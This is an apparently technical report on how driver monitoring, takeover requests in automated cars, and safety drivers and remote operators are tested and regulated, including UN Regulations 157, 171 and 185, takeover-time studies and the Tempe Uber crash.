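Regulation 171 is still the main law for partial automation. Its warning deadlines suit a scripted track test, in which the driver can look away until the car begins to stop itself while instruments record whether each warning meets its deadline. A few track runs can only sample the car's strategy for handling repeated glances away from the road, so checking that requirement depends more on auditing the manufacturer's documents. Drives on public roads add traffic and changing light.

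The EU allows a car to switch off its distraction warning while partial automation is active, provided the automation has suitable driver monitoring of its own. A driver looking down at 130 km/h would then get a first warning after up to 5 seconds instead of 3.5, about 54 metres later. Regulation 171 covers more directions of gaze and has stronger consequences for a driver who ignores its warnings. But the evidence that drivers take longer looks away with automation on is a reason to give the first warning sooner, and makers are free to do so.

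The United States is at an earlier stage. NHTSA's exploratory comparison of gaze algorithms, described above, did not produce a pass-or-fail test for cars. *Driver State Monitoring Technology Review*, from the British transport research company TRL, includes NHTSA's plans in a roadmap of future developments. The closest American equivalent to the European tests is the IIHS rating, which is voluntary.

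### How many alerts would be false

A driver will put up with a system that is usually right when it interrupts. How often it is right depends on how accurate the system is and also on how often the driver is really distracted. If *r* is the number of real episodes per hour, *d* the share that the system detects and *f* the number of false alerts per hour, then:

share of alerts that are false = *f* / (*f* + *d* × *r*)

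Euro NCAP's guidance to manufacturers suggests 0.05 false alerts per hour for long distraction, or one every 20 hours, with an 80 per cent detection rate for most types of glance. For drowsiness it suggests 0.5 false alerts per hour and a 40 per cent detection rate. These figures are indicative and are not pass marks. The rates of real episodes in the table are assumptions, because drivers vary widely.

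| In 100 hours of driving | Real episodes | Detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction, once every 2 hours | 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Long distraction, once every 20 hours | 5 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Drowsiness, once every 20 hours | 5 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

The first two rows describe the same system in the same kind of car, but its warnings are mostly right for the more distractible driver and mostly wrong for the careful one. Careful drivers therefore have the best reason to switch off the warnings, which EU law lets them do for each trip.

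The poor result in the drowsiness row may still be acceptable, because a false suggestion to take a break does little harm, while a driver who falls asleep undetected may die. However, a driver who has dismissed 25 wrong suggestions may also dismiss the correct one. A maker could reduce this harm by making the first drowsiness alert mild and saving the loud warning for when the driver's eyes are closed.

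Drivers may also disagree with the guidance about which alerts are false. Under the guidance, an alert is false if it comes 2 seconds into a glance when the system should wait for 3, although the driver may well have needed it. An alert during a long look in the mirror could count as correct, but the driver would probably consider it false. Euro NCAP partly addresses this by having a test driver note irrelevant alerts on public roads. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature.

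Showing that a system rarely gives false alerts takes many hours of driving. The guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours by day and the same at night, or 60 to 200 hours in total. If a system gave no false alerts in *n* hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, with 95 per cent confidence. Sixty hours without a false alert would therefore be just enough to support the suggested rate of 0.05 per hour for long distraction. The suggested rates for sleep (0.005 per hour) and for an unresponsive driver (0.001 per hour) would need about 600 and 3,000 such hours, so 200 hours of recordings are too few to show that a system meets either rate.

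### What each kind of test can prove

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A test driver following a script | Whether the car detects a defined behaviour and warns on time | Whether real drivers behave that way, or respond to the warning |
| A simulator | How people respond to identical hazards that would be too dangerous to stage | Whether the camera copes with real sunlight, or whether people would take the same risks in traffic |
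| Unsuspecting drivers on a test track | Whether people in a real car act when something surprises them | How their habits change over weeks |
| Ordinary drivers on public roads | What people do once the car is familiar, including how they silence warnings | How they would handle a rare emergency, unless one happens |

Scripted tests work better for looking away from the road than for sleep. Anyone can look at a touchscreen on cue, but an alert person closing their eyes with their head upright is not much like someone nodding off. Euro NCAP lets manufacturers use earlier signs of drowsiness to improve sleep detection. A system that uses those signs might reasonably not classify an alert actor as asleep, so manufacturers may propose a different test if Euro NCAP accepts it.

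Simulators let people become drowsy without danger. The Commission accepts them for testing drowsiness systems, but the manufacturer must compare the simulator's data with data from the real vehicle and document the simulator's limitations. For instance, if the system relies on steering, people need to steer the simulator much as they steer the car.

### Does a pass mean that drivers stay engaged?

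The main criticism of these tests is that they measure whether the car responds to the driver's gaze, while the safety claim is about how drivers behave over months. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that some drivers did other things while still meeting the system's attention requirements. IIHS president David Harkey said that if drivers learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do". A scripted test cannot detect this because the test driver has no reason to get around the system and doesn't use it long enough to learn how.

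Makers can also tune their systems to the test. Euro NCAP told Auto Express that there is a way to beat any set of rules, and that from 2026 it would vary its driver-assistance tests to see how sensitive cars are to changes. Choosing at random where the test driver looks helps, but makers still know the full list of places the driver might look.

Repeatable tests can identify bad designs without a month of recordings. They can show, for example, that a car has no driver-facing camera or does not detect when the camera is covered. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partial automation driving systems lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) quotes Harkey as saying that at least one system did well in each IIHS category, so the fixes were readily available, some perhaps through a simple software update.

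The wheel-nudging study is weaker evidence against the tests than the San Antonio crash. The study involved Volvo's Pilot Assist, and IIHS rated a recent version of that system poor, so drivers had found a way around a design that the test would also have marked down. In the San Antonio crash, Ford's reminders had met every requirement. Adding brief looks up to the test script would close that gap, and Euro NCAP's tests of repeated glances partly do so.

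Some evidence suggests that the features IIHS rewards affect drivers' behaviour. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose systems let them steer alongside the automation are more inclined to take an active role. But it also cites two recent studies in which drivers did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders. A pass is good evidence that the car detects certain lapses and warns on time. To claim that the warnings keep working, a maker also needs long-term recordings of ordinary buyers, which can show whether they need fewer warnings over time or have only become quicker at clearing them.

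## Handing control back to a driver who was allowed to look away

The warnings described so far are for drivers who look away when they should be watching. Under conditional automation, the driver is allowed to look away, and the car alerts them when they need to take over. The maker therefore has to show that the driver will be driving properly by the time the car stops driving itself, and that the car can keep everyone safe if the driver never responds.

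Few buyers have been able to use such a system. Honda leased 100 cars equipped with one in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed in Germany. The German press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Because makers add and drop these options between model years, an assessor should check what a particular car offers. For Great Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* is the official page for checking which cars count as self-driving.

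### From the request to steady driving

Suppose the commuter from the first section is watching a film in a motorway jam when the car detects roadworks ahead. The takeover then has six steps:

1. The car recognises that it is reaching a limit. It may have known about the limit since the start of the trip, as with a motorway exit, or have just discovered it, as with roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. A fault in the system also counts.
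2. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up and puts down anything they are holding.
4. The driver works out what is happening, such as which lane has closed and whether another car is alongside.
5. The driver takes the wheel, and the car gives up control.
6. The driver steadies the car, correcting any early steering or braking that was too strong or too weak.

Drivers do not always follow this order. They can grab the wheel (step 5) before finishing step 4, which looks from the outside like a quick and successful takeover. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a synthesis of research on conditional automation, Feng (2026) notes that looking at the road, understanding it and being able to control the car develop at different rates.

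### What Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The rules below come from that later version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023).

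The table assumes that the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the driver does nothing, and the car brakes as soon and as firmly as the rules for a normal stop allow.

| Seconds after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual signal with sound or vibration, and stops any film or game on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 at the latest | Makes the request more intense, with vibration | 140 m |
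| 10 at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and begins a minimal risk manoeuvre | 360 m |
| 19 | Comes to a stop, after braking at 4 metres per second squared | 520 m |

The car must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before reaching a limit known in advance, which on these figures means at least 520 metres before a motorway exit. If something unexpected happens, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

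The driver can end the request by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive. The car may treat them as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. Steering firmly enough also switches the system off, as does braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel only triggers a takeover request, so braking alone does not leave the car with nobody steering.

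The system must not hand over to partial automation when it switches off. This removes one source of mode confusion, in which a driver who has just taken over wrongly assumes that the car has changed to a feature that still steers. The car may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver adjust, and automatic emergency braking must stay on.

A driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead at a row of cones passes these checks, even if they do not know which way the lane is about to go.

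### Who has to avoid the crash

Regulation 157's sensor requirements do not guarantee a driver 10 seconds to prevent a collision. At 130 km/h, the car must be able to detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres, a distance it covers in just over 4 seconds. If the car issued a takeover request on detecting a stopped lorry at that range, the driver would have less than half of the 10 seconds.

The 150 metres are meant for the car's own braking. At 5 metres per second squared, the car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, which leaves it roughly half a second to react. The same applies at 60 km/h, where the car covers the minimum range of 46 metres in less than 3 seconds. On a slippery road, where the car cannot brake that hard, it has to lower its maximum speed.

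The car must therefore deal with the immediate danger, and the driver's job is to take over the rest of the trip. The time budget is too short for a driver who may be watching a film to avoid an obstacle that has just come into view. A safety case that relies on the driver to do so in effect treats the system as partial automation.

### If nobody takes over

In a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car must stop where the risk is as low as circumstances allow. That could be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over at any point before it stops.

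Afterwards, the driver cannot use the system again until they switch the car off and on. This is stricter than the rule for partial automation, under which a driver loses the feature only after a second such stop.

After a severe fault, the car may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder. The maker has to declare in advance which faults lead to this. For ordinary requests, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre, and the maker may give drivers longer. With a longer wait, fewer cars stop in traffic because the driver was slow, but a car that has reached its limit keeps driving for longer. To choose the wait well, the maker needs to know how long drivers take to resume control.

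### How long drivers take

*Take over!* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) reported one of the first simulator experiments on handing control back to a distracted driver. Drivers who had been using a tablet received a request to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those given 5 seconds acted sooner but drove worse.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median takeover time was about 4.5 seconds when people had no other task and about 6 seconds when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Under the schedule in the table above, the slowest driver would have responded more than 6 seconds after the car had stopped. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*,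 cite the range of times to explain why researchers should report all the times, not only an average.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Take-over time averaged about 2.7 seconds across experiments, but the averages for individual experiments ranged from under 1 second to almost 20. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at.

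These results are more consistent than they seem. In many experiments, drivers face an imminent hazard and hurry to take over. When there is no hazard, they may finish what they are reading first. So a driver who took 25 seconds didn't necessarily need that long, and an average of 2.7 seconds, drawn largely from emergencies, is not evidence that drivers will take over within 10 seconds at a routine exit. A manufacturer needs data from the kinds of takeover request its own system will issue.

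Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Researchers have also run studies on test tracks and real roads, some using a hidden human driver to imitate automation, but Wang and Zhou describe these studies as small and scripted.

### Why averages mislead

A safety case depends on the slowest drivers, and an average says little about them. Takeover times cannot fall below zero and have a long tail of slow responses, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable model. This means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median time, *s* the standard deviation of the logarithm and *B* the time budget, then:

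share of drivers who are late = 1 − Φ( ln(*B*/*m*) / *s* )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose two groups of drivers both have a median of 3 seconds. The first has a log standard deviation of 0.5, and the second is more varied, at 0.7. For a budget of 10 seconds, ln(10/3) is about 1.2. Dividing by the first group's 0.5 gives 2.4, and about 0.8 per cent of the curve lies above that.

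| Time budget | Late in the first group (*s* = 0.5) | Late in the second group (*s* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15% | 23% |
| 7 seconds | 4.5% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 1.1% |

The average times are 3.4 and 3.8 seconds, a difference that few experiments would detect. But more than five times as many drivers in the second group have still not taken over after 10 seconds. If a fleet made 10,000 requests a day and each car began to stop when its driver had not taken over within 10 seconds, about 80 cars a day would start stopping with drivers like the first group, and about 430 with drivers like the second.

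A small study could easily miss this. A study of 30 drivers, each taking over once, would have a 79 per cent chance of seeing no late driver from the first group, and a 27 per cent chance even from the second. A maker would need to test about 300 drivers, with no late responses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers are late.

The model also covers only people who are able to respond. If one driver in a hundred is asleep or has collapsed, at least 1 per cent will be late however long the time budget is. An assessor should ask the maker to estimate these cases separately, because a curve fitted to data from alert volunteers does not include them.

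### Hands first, understanding later

Researchers often time the driver's response up to the first clear movement of the wheel or brake. Feng calls this time an incomplete measure of readiness, and the experiment by Gold and colleagues shows why, since the drivers who acted sooner drove worse. Measures of takeover quality include how hard the driver brakes, how sharply the car moves sideways and how close it comes to an obstacle.

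Takeover quality also depends on conditions outside the car. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes a simulator study in which surrounding traffic made takeovers slower and worse. The comparison of hazards by Azimi and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. A maker that tests takeovers only on an empty road will overestimate how well drivers take over in traffic.

The best evidence on what happens just after a handover on real roads comes from partial automation. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver carried on in the same lane or behind the same car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the minimum time to collision (the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) was lower in the 5 seconds after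 the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

Some of this is expected, because the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The recordings also came from cars fitted with openpilot, a system that owners add themselves, so these drivers may not be typical. But they were supposed to be watching the road, and in 65.6 per cent of takeovers involving braking or steering they had begun to act before the assistance switched off. A driver who had been reading a few seconds earlier would probably do no better. A test of conditional automation should therefore keep recording after the driver takes over, since the smallest margin may come later.

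### Sleep, other tasks, age and practice

Regulation 157 lets drivers look away, but they must stay available. The car has to issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds.

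A driver could be asleep for quite a long time before the car starts to stop. If both signs appeared just before the driver fell asleep, the car might take 30 seconds to notice. It could then sound a distinctive warning for up to 15 seconds before issuing a takeover request, and wait at least another 10 before starting to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 kilometres. The car is supposed to drive safely throughout, but the same delay would be far worse under partial automation.

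A driver who sleeps through every alert gets a controlled stop, but one who wakes up may be a harder case. People can stay groggy for minutes after waking, and a groggy person can still hold the wheel and face forwards. Azimi and colleagues cite research suggesting that long periods of conditional automation can themselves cause fatigue. A maker should test people who have just woken up, or show that its system detects drowsiness before the driver falls asleep.

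How well a driver takes over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. Azimi and colleagues cite findings that people who read look at the road less, and take over more slowly and less steadily, than people who listen to something. In the study that Pandey describes, a spoken task did not slow takeovers and only slightly reduced their quality. Regulation 157 requires the car to stop a film on its built-in screen when it issues a takeover request, but the car has no such control over a book or a handheld phone. Makers therefore have good reason to offer entertainment on built-in screens, and to test takeovers by drivers with a laptop on their knees as well.

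The evidence on age is somewhat reassuring. In *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control in highly automated driving*, Körber and colleagues (2016) compared 36 younger and 36 older drivers in a simulator. The older drivers coped as well as the younger ones, but braked more often and harder. However, people in their sixties and seventies who volunteer for simulator studies may be fitter than other drivers of that age. Azimi and colleagues also cite a finding that fixed characteristics such as driving experience explain little of the variation in reaction time.

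Practice has a clearer effect. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment. An average over several takeovers per person will therefore understate how long a first takeover takes. On the road, a driver's first takeover may come weeks after a demonstration at the dealer's, and months may pass between later ones. An assessor should ask for the results of first attempts separately.

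### When there is no request

A car can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected. Under Regulation 157, a fault that stops the system from meeting the requirements must trigger a request as soon as the car detects it. Some severe faults, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure, also make the car harder to drive by hand, so the driver may have to take over a damaged vehicle.

A silent failure, in which nothing has broken but the system misreads the road, is more difficult. The system might, for example, follow an old lane marking towards a barrier. It issues no takeover request, and the driver has no duty to notice the error. The United Nations' text says that a single misperception of this kind "should not" create a hazard. This is weaker than the "shall" it uses for most requirements, but the manufacturer must still demonstrate its strategy to the authority's satisfaction.

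The safety case should not rely on the driver to catch silent failures. Even some supervising drivers failed to act in the track experiments described earlier, and a driver who is allowed to read will be less likely to step in. The vehicle itself has to protect against these failures, for instance by comparing readings from different types of sensors.

### How Regulation 185 handles the transfer

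Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems on motorway-type roads. Regulation 185, which countries adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving systems in general. A matching global regulation, GTR 26, serves countries outside the UN approval scheme. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

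*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes features that need a "fallback user", a person who resumes driving on request, from features that do not. Before transferring control, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready. If that person is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state.

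According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the drafters relied more on the maker's safety case and monitoring in use than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach differs from a list of fixed times and suits a regulation that has to cover everything from cars to buses, but it leaves more room for argument about when a driver is ready.

That argument has already begun. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes to the transfer rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposals, and the table compares them with the older regulation.

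| Question | Regulation 157 | Proposed for Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the handover start? | With the takeover request | An advance notice to get ready would not count as the start |
| What happens to a film on the car's screen? | It stops with the request | The same, although music and navigation could continue |
| When is the driver ready? | When they hold the wheel and their gaze or head position shows attention | When they are in position to use the controls, are looking at the relevant areas and have responded appropriately |
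| How does control pass? | Steering support may fade after the system switches off | The system reduces its control as the driver takes over, and can take it back if the car becomes unsafe |
| What if the driver is not ready in time? | The car begins to stop, after at least 10 seconds | The system ends the handover, tells the driver why and brings the car to a mitigated risk condition |

Several of these proposals would add to Regulation 185 what Regulation 157 already states explicitly. Their sponsors evidently think that the general duty to deal with an unresponsive driver needs more detail. They also want the car to skip the handover when there is too little time for it, which fits the earlier calculation about obstacles.

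The October proposal would change the readiness test. A May 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required the driver to look at "the" area relevant to driving, but a driver about to change lanes needs to check the mirrors as well as the road ahead. The October proposal would allow for several areas. It would also require an appropriate response instead of a touch on the wheel. That comes closer to checking whether the driver has understood the situation, but a camera can detect a hand on the wheel much more easily than an appropriate response, and regulators would have to say what counts as appropriate.

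Letting the car take control back could prevent crashes in the first seconds after a handover, when margins may be at their smallest. It also creates a new risk that the driver or the car will act on a wrong assumption about who is driving. If the driver swerves around debris that the car has not detected, the car could misclassify the swerve as a loss of control and resist it. A maker that uses this option should test for errors by both the driver and the car.

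In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators to make the fallback user's role clear and not to transfer responsibility to the user while the system is driving. A gradual handover makes this harder because the user and the system are both driving for a second or two.

### Predicting whether the driver is ready

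If a car could predict that its driver would be slow to take over, it could issue the request sooner or not hand over at all. DeepTake (2021), a neural network developed at the University of Virginia and elsewhere, was an early attempt at this. It used vehicle data, biometric signals and drivers' own ratings to predict whether a driver would take over, how soon and how well. It was 96 per cent accurate in predicting whether the driver would take over, 93 per cent for timing and 83 per cent for takeover quality, which matters most for safety.

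Accuracy is also a poor measure of a readiness predictor when most drivers are ready. Suppose that 20 drivers in 1,000 are not. A predictor that classifies every driver as ready is 98 per cent accurate but useless, because it catches none of the 20. One that catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 49 ready drivers is far more useful, even though its accuracy is only 95 per cent. The assessor should ask how many unready drivers the system classifies as ready, because the system would hand control to them.

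SafeSCAD, a research project involving the University of York, designed a system in which a neural network estimates the driver's attentiveness and a controller responds with alerts and changes of speed. The researchers generated the controller with probabilistic model checking, which calculates the chance of each outcome in a mathematical model of the driver and car. This can prove that the controller meets its targets within the model, but its performance on the road depends on how closely real drivers' responses match the model.

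Later work suggests that prediction is harder than it first looked, because it has to account for the hazard as well as the driver. Azimi and colleagues also cite evidence that people who feel they have less spare capacity take longer to take over, so it may be worth asking drivers how ready they feel.

Feng imagines a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the answer may show only cooperation. Because the car prompted the glance, it is less informative than a spontaneous one. A system trained on unprompted drivers may therefore do badly once the car starts prompting them.

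A question also takes time. At 130 km/h, the car travels more than 100 metres during a 3-second exchange, and the driver may be thinking about the answer when they should be looking at the cones. Feng recommends planning the conversation and the driving together, so that the car always has a safe option if the answer is late or unclear. In one test-track study that Feng cites, conversation made people seem more engaged, but it is unclear whether they took over any better.

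Another approach is to keep drivers informed before they have to take over. Pandey had people play a video game in a simulator while the car drove itself, and gave some of them vibrations that signalled what was happening on the road. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the road correctly, looked up less often and played the game just as well. This is promising for drivers whose eyes are busy, but the result concerns only what people knew about the road. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on such cues would still have to show that drivers who know more take over better, and that looking up less does not make them miss something the vibrations leave out.

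## Safety drivers and remote operators

The people who supervise a robotaxi work for the company, and no customer sits behind the wheel to take over. Safety drivers sit in test vehicles, and remote staff help vehicles that have nobody in the driver's seat. The company can select, train and monitor these people, which a carmaker cannot do with its customers, but it still has to show that they can do the job.

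| Role | What the person does | How soon they must act | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watches the road from the driver's seat and takes over when the vehicle makes a mistake | Within a few seconds, often without an alert | The person's attention at that moment |
| Remote assistant | Answers a vehicle's question, for example by suggesting a path around an obstruction | Within seconds or minutes | Whether the vehicle stays safe while it waits and rejects bad advice |
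| Remote driver | Steers and brakes the vehicle over a data link | Continuously, within fractions of a second | The link, the view it gives and the vehicle's speed |

Some teams have proposed moving the safety driver to a remote desk. A remote driver would have the same few seconds to react as one in the vehicle, minus the communication delay. *AV Safety with a Telepresent Driver or Remote Safety Operator* (2022) warns that making this safe "is no easy thing".

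### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted for automated driving hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last 6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
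|---|---|---|
| 6 | Is driving itself at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, which brings the pedestrian into a driver's normal field of view | Is looking down |
| 2.0 | Reaches the last point at which full braking could stop it in time | Is looking down |
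| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for 1 second | Is looking down |
| 1.0 | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Uber had programmed the 1-second pause so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the safety driver could take over if the danger was real. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. But the system predicted the collision 0.8 seconds too late for the car to stop in time. The design therefore depended on the safety driver seeing the pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

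Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest the braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Uber's safety driver spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A camera recorded her, but supervisors rarely reviewed such videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number could have been much higher.

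The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more test vehicles.

### Why a better vehicle can be harder to supervise

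Bloomfield and colleagues, of the safety consultancy Adelard, argue that safety drivers may become less effective as the vehicle improves, partly because they have to intervene less often. Their vigilance declines, and because they know that real emergencies are rare, they may mistake the signs of one for a false alarm.

The other reason is that testing changes which faults remain. Engineers correct the faults that safety drivers notice, so a larger share of those left are hard to notice or deal with. A safety driver will notice on the first day if the car drifts over lane markings, but a car that occasionally mispredicts where a pedestrian is going may seem normal until the last second or two.

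Suppose a vehicle makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its safety driver misses 1 in 100. One error then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If engineers make such errors ten times rarer but the safety driver now misses 1 in 5, one goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. A safety case for road testing therefore has to consider both the vehicle's expected failures and how well people catch failures of that kind, as Koopman and Osyk (2019) recommend in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

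The evidence for the first reason is reasonable but not uniform. The NTSB cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures when they were rare. The flight simulation described earlier showed no clear effect of this kind, but the faults in it were never rare. The second reason is plausible, but Bloomfield and colleagues offer no measurements of it. A company could look for the effect in its records by checking whether safety drivers are catching a growing share of faults late.

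Companies often count disengagements, the occasions when the automation switches off or the safety driver takes over. A falling count is poor evidence of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate can fall because drivers have come to trust the vehicle, even though the vehicle has not changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that the count leaves out dangers that neither the car nor the driver recognised and that caused no harm only by luck. It also warns that companies may try to lower the count instead of improving safety.

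### What controls a company can use

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with stricter controls.

| Control | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Driving-record checks; drug tests in policy but only sporadically in practice | Drug tests before hiring and at random |
| Training | At least 3 weeks, including track exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians | At least 3 weeks, with yearly recertification |
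| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Monitoring | Video that supervisors rarely watched | A camera that triggers a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor |

Selection and training are necessary, but the Tempe crash shows their limits. The NTSB ruled out the safety driver's licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and Uber's track exercises had specifically prepared its staff for jaywalkers. Such drills can show that people know how to respond when they expect a test, but not whether they will still be watching the road after a month of uneventful shifts. Introducing unannounced faults on a closed track, late in a normal shift, would be a better test of their attention.

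Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented this crash either, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. They may still prevent other crashes. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a test-track study of conditional automation, cites earlier work that found signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. If that also applies to safety drivers, a break every two hours comes late, and switching seats more often might help.

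A second person in the vehicle can spot hazards that the driver misses and can notice if the driver is watching television. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people when Uber had cut back to one. If each person independently missed 1 hazard in 10, they would both miss 1 in 100. But two people on the same dull road may both get bored, or each may rely on the other, so the real benefit is probably smaller. The benefit also depends on the second person's task. Uber's original second operator recorded events on a laptop, whereas the later one also had to watch the road.

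Live monitoring addresses the Tempe failure most directly, because it detects a long look away from the road while there may still be time to correct it. A safety driver also has a supervisor who can act on repeated warnings, whereas the commuters had none and learned to silence them. The NTSB said only that adding the second person and live monitoring "begins to address" the oversight problems. Uber also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph and confined testing to a one-mile loop, so no one could tell from a good record afterwards which control had worked.

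### Helping a vehicle from a distance

Remote assistants do not normally have to prevent a collision. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants answer questions but do not continuously watch particular vehicles, and that the vehicle can use or reject their advice. Aurora's driverless trucks work in a similar way, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), one of seven company letters to US Senator Edward Markey.

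A delay on the link matters little if the vehicle is safe in the meantime, but it matters much more to a remote driver, who sees the road as it was a moment ago and whose steering reaches the car a moment later. A delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second to the driver's reaction time. In that half second, the car travels about 10 metres at 45 mph, 2.2 metres at 10 mph and less than half a metre at 2 mph. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), based on the letters and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office knows of no established limit for remote assistance.

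Remote staff see only what the cameras capture and the link transmits. They cannot lean forward to see past a parked van or feel the vehicle move. Motional gives its remote staff access to the exterior cameras and sensors but not to sound from the cabin.

They also have to switch tasks suddenly. A Waymo agent may deal with one vehicle for a few seconds and then get a question about a different scene. Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that type, which should help. But it measures its agents' speed as well as their accuracy, which may encourage them to answer before they understand the scene. An assessor should check whether the fastest answers contain more errors. The letters describe training and audits but give no error rates.

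A remote assistant's wrong answer can affect what the vehicle does. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although all seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can reject a path if it detects a cyclist there, but it may be least able to check an answer when it requested help because it could not interpret the scene. Testers should therefore give vehicles wrong advice on purpose, especially about the kinds of scene that prompt requests for help.

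### How many people does a fleet need?

Suppose 1,000 robotaxis are on the road and each asks for help once every two hours. That makes 500 requests an hour. If each takes 3 minutes, or 0.05 hours, then:

average number of staff occupied = 500 × 0.05 = 25

Twenty-five people would not be enough, because requests come in bunches. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few are long.

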